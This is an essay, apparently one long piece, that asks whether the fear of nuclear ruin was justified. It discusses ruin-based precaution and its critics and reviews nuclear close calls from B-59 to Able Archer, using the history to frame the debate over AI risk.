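# Nuclear weapons as a fear of civilizational ruin, and what the case implies for AI

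## The ruin argument, the objection to it, and what would count as vindication

The United States dropped two nuclear weapons on Japanese cities in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. For most of that time, scientists, governments and much of the public have feared that a nuclear war would bring ruin, meaning a loss from which civilization could not recover, such as extinction or permanent collapse. Some researchers now warn that artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than humans could also bring ruin. Critics reply that people have made such predictions about technology for a century and civilization has survived. People usually answer these critics by pointing to nuclear weapons, a danger that many of the critics take seriously even though the feared war has not happened.

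The critics' lists of failed fears overlap a good deal. Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, resource depletion, overpopulation, global warming and AI. It dates the habit of predicting ruin to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, and that air power would contribute to this more than any other force. The Second World War killed around seven percent of Europe's population, roughly the share that died in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century. *Will AI Destroy the World?*, by the economist Jeffrey Miron, cites a 1946 warning from a group of scientists led by Albert Einstein that atomic bombs would "surely destroy our civilization", and notes that they have not.

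But the critics disagree about where nuclear war belongs. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the center's James Lewis calls AI the latest in a series of panics, including famine, overpopulation and peak oil, that all proved wrong. He makes an exception for global nuclear war, which "alone posed real existential threat" and which he regards as the ancestor of the imaginary catastrophes that followed. Yet the same fear is on Landau-Taylor's list of failures. They differ partly over the facts and partly because "the fear of nuclear war" is a bundle of predictions, and a person can accept one and reject another.

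### Ruin-based precaution

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give a precise version of the argument for caution in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, a paper aimed mainly at genetically modified crops. They argue that if an action is suspected of risking severe harm to health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it unless science can establish its safety with near-certainty, and the burden of proof lies on the people who propose it. They reserve this rule for harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be reversed. The core of their position is ruin-based precaution, the view that people should avoid actions that carry a real chance of ruin, whatever the expected benefits.

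The phrase "whatever its expected benefits" rules out ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. Taleb and colleagues argue that this method fails when one of the possible losses is ruin. Their model is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot return to the table. Mathematicians call such a state an absorbing barrier, because a process can enter it but never leave. If harm is the amount of destruction added up over the time it lasts, destruction that lasts forever is infinite harm. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can offset it.

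This premise is very strong. Taken literally, it would let even the faintest chance of ruin override everything else, so the word "real" in the rule has to exclude such chances. Taleb and colleagues exclude them by treating some risks as practically zero, reasoning that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years.

Their other argument needs no infinities. Suppose that an action carries a probability *p* of ruin each time someone takes it. The chance of surviving it once is 1 − *p*. If the occasions are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that ruin strikes at some point is

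1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in ten thousand, the figure Taleb and colleagues use for an individually small risk, the chance of ruin is about 1 percent after 100 exposures, 9.5 percent after 1,000, 63 percent after 10,000, and above 99 percent after 50,000. A person who judges each exposure separately finds every one reasonable but is nearly certain to be ruined eventually. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

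Ruin is inevitable only if the argument's conditions hold. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance of ruin in this example would never exceed two in ten thousand, however many exposures there were. Even if the conditions do hold, ruin may take a very long time. At one in ten thousand per year, the chance of ruin over a century is only about 1 percent. The formula is still the right starting point for nuclear weapons, because a state that keeps them is exposed again every year. The chance of ruin then depends on the annual risk, which is the probability that an event happens in a given year, on how many years the weapons exist, and on whether anyone reduces that risk.

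### Two forms of the objection

The "proves too much" objection is the claim that ruin-based precaution must be wrong because it would also have forbidden technologies that turned out safe or beneficial. The objection has a historical version and a logical one.

The historical form of the objection is that fears of this kind have never come true, so the next one will not either. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) bases this argument on Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* forecast mass famine. The world's population has since grown from three and a half billion to more than eight billion, agricultural efficiency has tripled, and the famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen. The article compares him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who wrote in 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI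 is that everyone dies. It also lists harms that it attributes to belief in Ehrlich's forecast, including forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. And it repeats a fair question from Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich: how many years must pass without the world ending before people conclude that the reason given was wrong?

These cases are sounder than the general conclusion drawn from them. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that one failed fear shows only that fears sometimes fail. People also worried too little about tobacco and about lead in gasoline. To support a rule of thumb, a critic would have to show that needless panic is more common than neglect, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could. Both sides also choose examples that suit them, as in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*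 (2025). Yudkowsky and his co-author cite dangers that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl, and the reviewer answers with Malthus on population and the Y2K computer bug, but concedes that a serial prophet of doom can still be right. The conclusion depends on the reference class, the set of past cases with which a new case is compared to judge how likely an outcome is. By Alexander's standard, a single justified fear of nuclear war would not show that the fear of AI is justified either.

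A ruined civilization compiles no lists, so any list of past fears of ruin will contain only those that did not come true, whether the danger was imaginary or large. This is why Taleb and colleagues reject the appeal to experience. They argue that evidence of ruin by definition arrives too late, and that nobody calls Russian roulette safe because the last player lived. This argument does not protect Ehrlich, because the famines he forecast would have left survivors to record them.

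The objection starts from the fact that nearly anything can hurt somebody, and its logic does not depend on history. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, applies the precautionary principle to AI in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he derives it from uncertainty about the future. A writer in the magazine *Reason*, discussing a Hawaii bill that would apply the principle to AI, takes it to require proof that a product will never harm anyone, and observes that hardly any technology from fire and the wheel onward could meet that standard.

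Cass Sunstein (2002) goes further in *The Paralyzing Principle*, arguing that the precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because refusing a technology has victims too. A slow approval process protects patients from badly tested drugs but denies others drugs that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. His most detailed example is a proposal to tighten the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would have cost over $200 million a year. It might have saved as few as six lives a year or more than 100. Spending on regulation also makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein grants that the size of this effect is in dispute, with estimates from one death for every $7 million spent to one for every $50 million. At the $7 million estimate, spending $200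 million would cause nearly 30 deaths. A regulator required to avoid every possible harm could then neither tighten the limit nor leave it alone. In the longer *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applies the same thought to AI in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

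Sunstein attacks a broader rule than the one Taleb and colleagues propose. He objects to a strong version of the precautionary principle, which demands regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, and he calls the weak versions unobjectionable. Taleb and colleagues adopt the strong version's burden of proof but apply it only to ruin. Deaths from arsenic or delayed medicines are terrible, but they are not ruin. Sunstein's objection therefore applies to their rule only where caution could itself end in ruin. The objection is strong in such cases, because if both options carry infinite expected harm, the calculation cannot rank them, even by their benefits. Nuclear weapons may be one of these cases. A government that keeps them runs some risk of a catastrophic war every year, but it may fear that giving them up would invite one.

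### The weapons and how states hold them

The earliest nuclear weapons were fission bombs. In a fission bomb, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium or plutonium, which releases energy and more neutrons. These split further nuclei in a chain reaction that lasts about a millionth of a second. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952, had a force of around ten million tonnes of TNT.

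At first only aircraft could carry these weapons, and a bomber needs hours to reach a distant target. A long-range missile needs about half an hour, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take less. Lewis, writing for CSIS, says the threat to whole societies began when states put their warheads on such missiles. To get as much warning as they can, the United States and Russia use satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines, and then ground radars to detect the approaching warheads. If these systems indicate an attack, leaders have minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

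They feel pressed to decide because of deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. A state can hide some of them, mainly in submarines. It can also keep missiles ready to fire before the enemy's warheads land, but then a false warning could start a nuclear war.

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak number of nuclear warheads at about 70,300 in 1986, with most of the reduction since then coming in the 1990s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them American or Russian. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, some 130 more than a year before; the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement.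 Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. New START, the treaty that had limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. All these warhead figures are estimates, since governments keep the exact numbers secret.

### Five claims inside one fear

A person who feared nuclear ruin in, say, 1960 may have believed any or all of the following.

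1. **The destructive mechanism is real.** The weapons can do the kind of damage that people attribute to them. Physics, weapons tests and the records of Hiroshima and Nagasaki bear on this.
2. **War could start unintentionally.** A mistaken warning, an accident or a crisis that leaders fail to control could set it off. The evidence lies in military and government records.
3. **A large war would ruin civilization.** This is a conditional claim, so years of peace cannot test it. Researchers have to rely on models of climate and food supply, and on what they know of how societies recover.
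4. **Such a war was likely.** This is a claim about probability, and it needs a number, or at least a range, before anyone can check it.
5. **It would happen by a stated date.** The calendar settles this one.

A prediction is vindicated when later evidence shows that it was justified, which is different from its coming true. The absence of nuclear war before 2000 refuted anyone who had called it certain by then, but not someone who had given it a one-in-five chance. The 1946 warning that Miron quotes makes a claim about ruin and also, with the word "surely", a claim of near-certainty. The absence of war so far counts against the near-certainty but not against the claim about ruin.

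The critics' disagreement is easier to follow when claims about mechanism, date and ruin are separated. Landau-Taylor's main charge in Palladium is that prophets of doom leap from a mechanism that is "possible in principle" to a date, "happening soon". But he also disputes ruin. Nuclear bombs could kill a hundred million people, he writes, and survivors would rebuild as they have after other wars. Lewis thinks that a war with thousands of weapons, a few decades ago, would have killed hundreds of millions and destroyed entire economies, and that smaller arsenals have since reduced the danger. The two men may have different wars in mind. A claim about ruin needs to specify the size of the arsenal, since the arsenal of 1986 was nearly six times the size of today's.

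"Partly vindicated" means that different claims receive different verdicts, not that the fear was half right or that the chance of war was about even. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam has a crack, that it will fail by spring, and that its collapse would drown the town below. The dam holds through spring, but inspectors find the crack. The engineer was right about the crack and wrong about the date, and nobody yet knows whether a collapse would drown the town.

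Ruin-based precaution needs only some of the five claims. The essential one is that a large nuclear war would ruin civilization. If that is false, nuclear war is a recoverable catastrophe, and the case for avoiding it has to rest on cost-benefit analysis. The argument does not need the date, or the claim that war was likely, since a real chance of war is enough. It does not strictly need the claim about unintentional war either, because leaders could also start a nuclear war on purpose, though a threat of retaliation is least able to prevent a war that nobody chose.

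## False alarms and crises that could have led to nuclear war

The claim that a nuclear war could start unintentionally rests on events in which people with a role in using nuclear weapons believed, or had reason to believe, that an attack had begun. Some were false alarms, meaning warnings of a nuclear attack when none was under way. Others were crises in which one side misread the other's actions. Writers often call all of these events close calls because they might have led to the use of nuclear weapons in war but did not.

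Before a warning leads to a launch, an operator usually has to believe it and pass it on, commanders have to take it to a leader, the leader has to decide to fire, and crews have to carry out the order. The six events below are among the best known, and they stopped at very different points in this sequence.

### The submarine B-59, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island. Four Soviet diesel submarines were already nearing Cuba. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, each carried a nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about, and the captains had oral instructions to use it if an American attack holed the hull. Serhii Plokhy's history of the crisis, quoted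 in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Folly* (2021), puts the warhead at 10 kilotons, about two-thirds the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The captains did not need Moscow's permission. According to *Too Close for Comfort* (Patricia Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London institute Chatham House, on three of the submarines the captain and the political officer had to agree. On the fourth, B-59, three senior officers had to agree: the captain, Valentin Savitsky; the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov; and Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the whole submarine brigade.

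American ships planned to signal the submarines to surface by dropping small practice charges. On 24 October Washington sent Moscow a description of the signal, but the captains said in later interviews that they never received it. On 27 October destroyers found B-59 and began dropping the charges.

The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board. The Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi published it in a 2002 book, and the National Security Archive translated it as *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. By Orlov's account, the batteries were almost flat, the temperature in the compartments was between 45 and 50 degrees Celsius, and men were fainting from the bad air. Charges exploded beside the hull for about four hours, and then something stronger exploded. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff,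 summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to prepare it. "We're going to blast them now!" he shouted. Then he controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Orlov describes a consultation, but not a vote or a veto by Arkhipov, as many retellings do. Plokhy's history does not confirm a vote either, according to Arms Control Wonk's review, *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The version in which one man refuses while the other two are ready to fire probably comes largely from the rule that all three had to agree.

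A second account is much less alarming. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, attribute it to a 2007 work by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya. In this account, Arkhipov did help to calm Savitsky, but Savitsky never wanted to launch and the submarine never came close to launching. However, Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that poor communications and failing equipment might more than once have led the commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a captain can contemplate a launch without being close to ordering one.

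Later testimony places the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, rather than while it was submerged. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a speech he gave in Moscow in 1997, Arkhipov said that when the submarine came up that night, aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres overhead, dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. He said a captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it. According to Arkhipov, the shock instead left the captain, Savitsky, physically unable to give orders, and within moments it was clear that the plane was not aiming at them.

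Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told a different story in a 2012 interview with Savranskaya (summarised in National Security Archive, 2022). He said Savitsky believed the war had started and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

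Anatoly Leonenko, an officer of the torpedo crew, and Viktor Mikhailov, the navigator, also left recollections, which Plokhy used. As Peace News summarises them, Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied once under water and again on the surface. In this account he did get below and had the torpedo prepared against the destroyer *Cony*. Arkhipov, who had seen the *Cony* flash an apology for the aircraft's behaviour, then shouted down to stop.

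The witnesses disagree about whether the order on the surface was given, blocked or partly carried out. Ketov was not aboard B-59, and the others were recalling, decades later, a night of extreme heat and exhaustion. Documents do not settle the question, because the report that the captains drafted in December 1962 omits the incident. The best-supported claim is that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied at least once, which three crew members remembered. He would still have needed two other officers to agree before firing it, and there is no good evidence that they agreed or that he pressed them to. But nobody outside the submarine could have stopped him, and the Americans did not know they were provoking a submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo.

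It is unclear whether a single torpedo would have led to a general nuclear war. According to an article in the Big Issue, it would have left Kennedy few options but to respond in kind. That is plausible, since the weapon might have destroyed a whole group of American ships at the height of the crisis, but Kennedy had worked hard that week to avoid a first exchange of fire with a Soviet submarine.

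On the same day as the B-59 incident, control over nuclear weapons also passed in practice to American fighter pilots. An American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters chased it. Lewis and colleagues recount that, because of the raised alert, the two American fighters sent to escort it home carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Formally, only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot, alone in his cockpit, was physically able to fire them.

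### Warnings of missiles that did not exist

The next four events began with alerts from warning systems. In each, the people who first saw the alert had no weapons to fire, but they could influence the response through what they told their superiors.

On 9 November 1979, the screens of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a Soviet nuclear attack. Somebody had left an exercise tape in the system, and it was feeding a test scenario into the live display. Lewis and colleagues report that NORAD checked a separate set of radars and found that the attack was not real. Missiles would have been launched only if that check had failed to expose the error and the president had then decided to launch.

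The Soviet leadership heard about it anyway. In a message to President Jimmy Carter, which the State Department has since released, Leonid Brezhnev asked what kind of mechanism "allows a possibility of such incidents". His question points to the danger that a country raising its readiness in response to a false alarm may look to the other side as if it is preparing to attack.

NORAD then changed its rules on the evidence needed for a launch on warning, which means firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land. Less than seven months after the first alarm, at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, General William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles. In a second call, Odom confirmed the attack and corrected the number to 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski was due to inform the president, Odom called a third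 time to say that no other warning system had detected any missiles. A faulty computer chip had caused this second false alarm.

The same kind of safeguard worked on both occasions, as independent sensors detected no attack. In 1980, however, it worked only after the warning had passed through the military and reached the man whose next task was to tell President Carter. Carter would still have had to believe the warning and order a response, and he would have had only minutes to ask questions.

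The best-known false alarm was Soviet. On the night of 25 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering another officer's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites. Relations with the United States were very bad, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles.

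Protocol required Petrov to report the warning to his superiors at once, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He doubted the warning because Soviet doctrine held that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not detect the missiles' trails. He reported it as a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that sunlight reflecting off the Earth had caused the satellite's error.

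Lewis and colleagues allow that somebody higher up might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov, although he is sometimes described as having prevented a nuclear war single-handedly. Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would have had to decide how to respond, and they would have seen the same five apparent missiles. Because he judged the alarm to be false, they never had to make that decision in a few minutes, with their own warning centre reporting that the attack was real.

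His reasoning was good, but it depended on what the false alarm looked like. It would not have helped Brzezinski, who was wrongly told of an attack by 2,200 missiles, which matched what a first strike was expected to look like. The only protection in that case was that the other sensors did not confirm the attack.

The last of the four alarms went furthest up the chain of command. On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and its first stage came from a retired American missile. The rocket looked to Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk like a Trident, the missile American submarines carry. Norway had told Russia about the launch in a letter dated 21 December 1994, which gave the range of dates, the launch site and the expected landing area. Most likely nobody passed the letter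 on to the radar crews.

Russian officers considered whether the rocket was meant to blind their radars before a larger strike. A single rocket would make a poor surprise attack on its own, but one high-altitude nuclear explosion can produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics. Within minutes President Boris Yeltsin had one of the three briefcases through which Russia's leaders could authorise a launch open in front of him. He spoke by telephone for several minutes with General Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, who had another, until the rocket's path showed that it would land outside Russia.

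The equipment worked on this occasion. The radars detected a real rocket and tracked it accurately, and that tracking ended the alarm. A launch depended chiefly on Yeltsin's decision, and nothing in Lewis and colleagues' account suggests that he was inclined to fire.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, Soviet leaders may have mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a war. NATO practised for a conflict in Europe every autumn. In Able Archer 83, a command exercise held from 7 to 11 November, staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear weapons. They worked through the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons and simulated every stage of alert up to the highest.

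Able Archer looked more threatening from Moscow than its planners intended. The United States was about to station new Pershing II missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that NATO could use them in a first strike. Soviet intelligence was running a large programme, Operation RYAN, to look for signs of such a strike, and Soviet planners worried that an attack might be disguised as an exercise. Able Archer showed some of the signs they were looking for. It used a new message format and new release procedures, and heads of government took part, including the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The organisers had meant to include President Ronald Reagan, but his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, worried about how Moscow would see such a realistic drill, and Reagan stayed out.

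Soviet forces reacted to the exercise. Lewis and colleagues report that air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert on 8 and 9 November and that combat flight operations stopped from 4 to 10 November. At about the same time, Moscow incorrectly told its intelligence officers in London that American bases had gone on alert. Some evidence also suggests that the chief of the General Staff had moved to a wartime bunker. The speculation stopped when the exercise ended.

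A former chief historian of the CIA has credited Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer secretly working for Britain, with keeping the war scare from escalating by warning the West of Soviet fears. His warning seems unlikely to have done this during the exercise, which continued until 11 November. Peter Pry, who has also written about the scare, finds it inconceivable that Western authorities would have let the exercise continue if they had clear evidence that it might provoke a strike. It is more certain that Gordievsky's reports later helped persuade Reagan that Soviet leaders really did fear an American attack.

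Intelligence assessments from 1984 conflict. An American estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war, while British defence intelligence staff wrote that the Russians seemed to have reacted "in an unprecedented way" to the exercise. General Andrian Danilevich, who served on the Soviet General Staff, later said that there was never a war scare at its headquarters and that nobody there expected an immediate strike.

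The historian Simon Miles agrees with Danilevich. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article that draws on the archives of former Warsaw Pact states, he argues that Able Archer did not bring the two sides close to nuclear war. His case has some force, because a near miss would have required Soviet leaders not only to fear an attack in general but also to believe that this exercise was hiding one, and to be ready to strike first. The known military measures, such as raising the air force's alert, were precautions and fall well short of that.

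A record of what the Politburo and the General Staff discussed that week would settle the matter, but Moscow had not released one when Lewis and colleagues wrote. Allied archives are only a partial substitute, because Soviet leaders did not tell their allies everything. On the present evidence, Able Archer is a good example of how an exercise can feed a fear of attack, but the case that it nearly led to nuclear war is weak.

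### Three surveys of the same record

Three groups of researchers have gone through the whole list of such events, and they reach very different conclusions.

Lewis and colleagues found 13 cases between 1962 and 2002, including all six events above, in which people contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. They left out weapons accidents. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they think deliberate manoeuvring drove the escalation there. They conclude from documents, testimony and interviews that the risk of inadvertent use is "higher than had been widely considered", and that individuals often prevented such use by disobeying protocol.

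An example of such disobedience comes from November 1962. British and American intelligence had given their agent Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, a telephone code to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. He was to call twice, a minute apart, and take three short breaths during each call. Gervase Cowell, the British officer in Moscow who received the calls, guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and broken the code, and he did not report the warning to London, though he was supposed to.

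Other cases on the list are weaker. During the Cuban crisis, British nuclear bomber crews sat in their aircraft for some hours at five minutes' readiness. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted preparations to stay unobtrusive, and nobody received a false warning. Another case comes from the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. An aide to one of Prime Minister Golda Meir's senior advisers later said that the Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had asked for preparations for a "nuclear demonstration" and that Meir had refused. If so, she made an important but ordinary decision. The Kargil conflict of 1999 between India and Pakistan is a stronger case. President Bill Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, that the Pakistani army had begun to prepare its nuclear weapons, and Sharif later said that he had not known.

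The French strategist Bruno Tertrais examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) to judge how near each had come to catastrophe. He concluded that almost none came close, and that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, behaved prudently. The historian Francis Gavin is nearly as sceptical. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

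Baum and colleagues compiled the broadest list because they wanted to cover every way in which a nuclear war might begin. Their 60 incidents include false alarms, political crises, terrorist groups that sought weapons, and accidental explosions that could have happened but did not. They decline to rate how close any of these incidents came to nuclear war. They write that closeness is "a matter of subtle historical interpretation", and they cite Lewis and colleagues on one side and Tertrais on the other to show that experts disagree.

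The length of each list is therefore little evidence of the danger, because it depends mostly on the rule for including cases. Lewis and colleagues chose their 13 cases because they looked like near use, so those cases cannot show how often an alarm is harmless. Tertrais began with alleged crises, some of which were bound to be weak, so it is no surprise that a large share were far from nuclear use. The judgments about individual events matter more, especially those about the few events that both sides would call the worst.

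### Why the same events support opposite readings

Baum and colleagues define a close call as a moment when a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons was just below the threshold at which it would use them. The inclination rises with war, crisis and false alarms. The threshold depends on such things as leaders' attitudes and the strength of the norm against nuclear use.

Nobody can observe *I* or *T*. The absence of a launch shows only that *I* stayed below *T*, not how close it came. The measure also depends on whose inclination counts. In Orlov's account of B-59, Savitsky's inclination may have briefly crossed his own threshold, while that of the submarine's three officers as a group stayed below theirs.

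A false alarm that somebody catches is evidence both that the warning system can fail and that its safeguards can work. In 1980, the failure of a cheap chip produced a convincing warning of an attack by 2,200 missiles, but other sensors exposed the error before the president had heard of it. Both Lewis and colleagues and Tertrais describe that night correctly, though the former stress the fault and the latter stresses the people who caught it.

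One way to judge how serious an event was is to count the safeguards it got past and those that were left. We learn nothing about the later checks from an alarm that the first one stops, but if only the fourth stops it, we learn that three failed. By this measure, the 1979 tape incident looks less serious than the 1980 chip failure, and the Norwegian rocket alarm, which reached the Russian president with his launch briefcase open, looks worse than both.

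But counting steps is not enough to judge how dangerous an event was because, in the terms of Baum and colleagues, an event can get far up the chain while the inclination to fire stays low. Yeltsin faced a single unexplained rocket when Russia and the United States were on fairly good terms, so he had strong reason to wait. Savitsky was hot, exhausted and cut off from Moscow, and he knew that a war might have begun. The 1995 rocket incident was therefore probably less dangerous than the one aboard B-59.

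The disagreement is also about whether prudent people are part of the safety system or a matter of luck. Armed forces select and train their officers, and they staff warning centres partly so that someone can question a machine's warning. On this view, the system worked when Petrov made his decision. But Petrov was covering somebody else's shift, and the rules required him to report an attack. Lewis and colleagues ask how long anyone can rely on a safeguard that depends on people breaking the rules, and whether every nuclear-armed country has it.

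The answer on this point differs from case to case. The two NORAD alarms are good evidence for Tertrais, because comparing separate sensors is a designed safeguard. If Ketov's story is true, B-59 is good evidence for Lewis and colleagues, since nobody planned for a signals officer to block a stairway.

Tertrais's reading also rests on the doubtful assumption that safeguards which worked separately would work when several are under strain at once. Petrov's doubts and Yeltsin's patience both came partly from thinking that a real attack was unlikely or would look different. Leaders have less reason to think so in a severe crisis, which also raises alert levels, shortens tempers and puts more weapons in the hands of people like the fighter pilots over Alaska. None of the four missile warnings described here came during such a crisis, so they do not show how well the safeguards would hold in one.

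The events show that the fear of war starting unintentionally was justified, even if it is unclear how close each one came to causing a war. Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and such reports have reached the most senior levels of government. On at least one occasion, a few tired men had both a nuclear weapon and the authority to use it while they thought they might be at war. How likely any of these events was to end in war is a separate question, and answering it requires estimating probabilities from the incidents.

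### Secrecy, and whether false alarms have become rarer

All three surveys rely on what governments and witnesses have disclosed. Lewis and colleagues say their cases may be a complete list or only a small part of one. Governments classify such events to protect military secrets and to avoid embarrassment, and the people who made the mistakes have little reason to talk.

The B-59 incident shows that a near-disaster can stay hidden for decades. The National Security Archive found that the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. A Russian newspaper printed a version in 1995, but the story became widely known only after a 2002 conference in Havana. A careful historian surveying the Cuban crisis in 1990 would have missed what many now regard as its most dangerous moment. American sources could not have filled the gap, because the Americans did not know that the submarine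 carried a nuclear torpedo.

Governments also choose what to release. The State Department asked for a "sanitized version" of the 1984 intelligence estimate on Soviet fears to share with NATO allies. Nate Jones, who studies the declassified files on Able Archer, explains that American officials did not want to tell the allies the exercise might have raised the risk of war, in case some reconsidered taking new American missiles. An estimate that plays down the danger is weaker evidence if its readers had a reason to want that.

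Secrecy also distorts comparisons between countries. Britain and the United States have released more information than most, so they appear in the lists more often than they would if every country were equally open. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn against treating this lack of information as evidence of safety.

Formerly secret files can also make an incident look less dangerous, as Miles argues the Warsaw Pact archives do for Able Archer. Witnesses also have their own motives. Arkhipov believed that the newspaper article about B-59 was part of a plan to defame the Soviet armed forces, and the National Security Archive, which has documented the incident extensively, says the incident has inspired many sensationalist accounts.

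It is hard to say whether false alarms have become rarer, for the same reasons. The last false missile warning on the Chatham House list is the Norwegian rocket of 1995. The two later cases, both between India and Pakistan, came from conflicts that escalated. NORAD tightened its standards of evidence after the alarm of 1979, and the Soviet system that gave Petrov a false warning was by all accounts a poor one. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet general who worked on nuclear command and control, blamed its frequent alarms on unreliable technology. Decades of better satellites and computers have very likely brought some improvement.

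The gap in the public list since 1995 could mean that alarms have become rare, or that the files are not yet open. Mistakes have not stopped altogether. Baum and colleagues include the Hawaii alert of January 2018, when a state agency wrongly told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way. That message went to the public rather than to a military commander, so it was several steps further from a launch than the warning Petrov saw.

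Airlines learn from open investigations of their accidents. Lewis and colleagues point out that nuclear states deliberately withhold comparable information about false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number per year is falling. Even if it were, that would not show that individual alarms had become less dangerous. The United States and Russia still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, so a leader who receives a false warning today has about as little time to respond as Brzezinski had in 1980.

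## Accidents with nuclear weapons

A state that wants to retaliate within minutes has to keep complete nuclear weapons on or near the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them. In the 1960s the United States also kept some of its nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Aircraft can crash and fuel can catch fire, so this readiness led to weapons accidents, which are unintended events in which a nuclear weapon is damaged, lost or endangered. The worry is that a weapon might explode, and that somebody might mistake the explosion for an attack.

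### What it takes to set off a bomb

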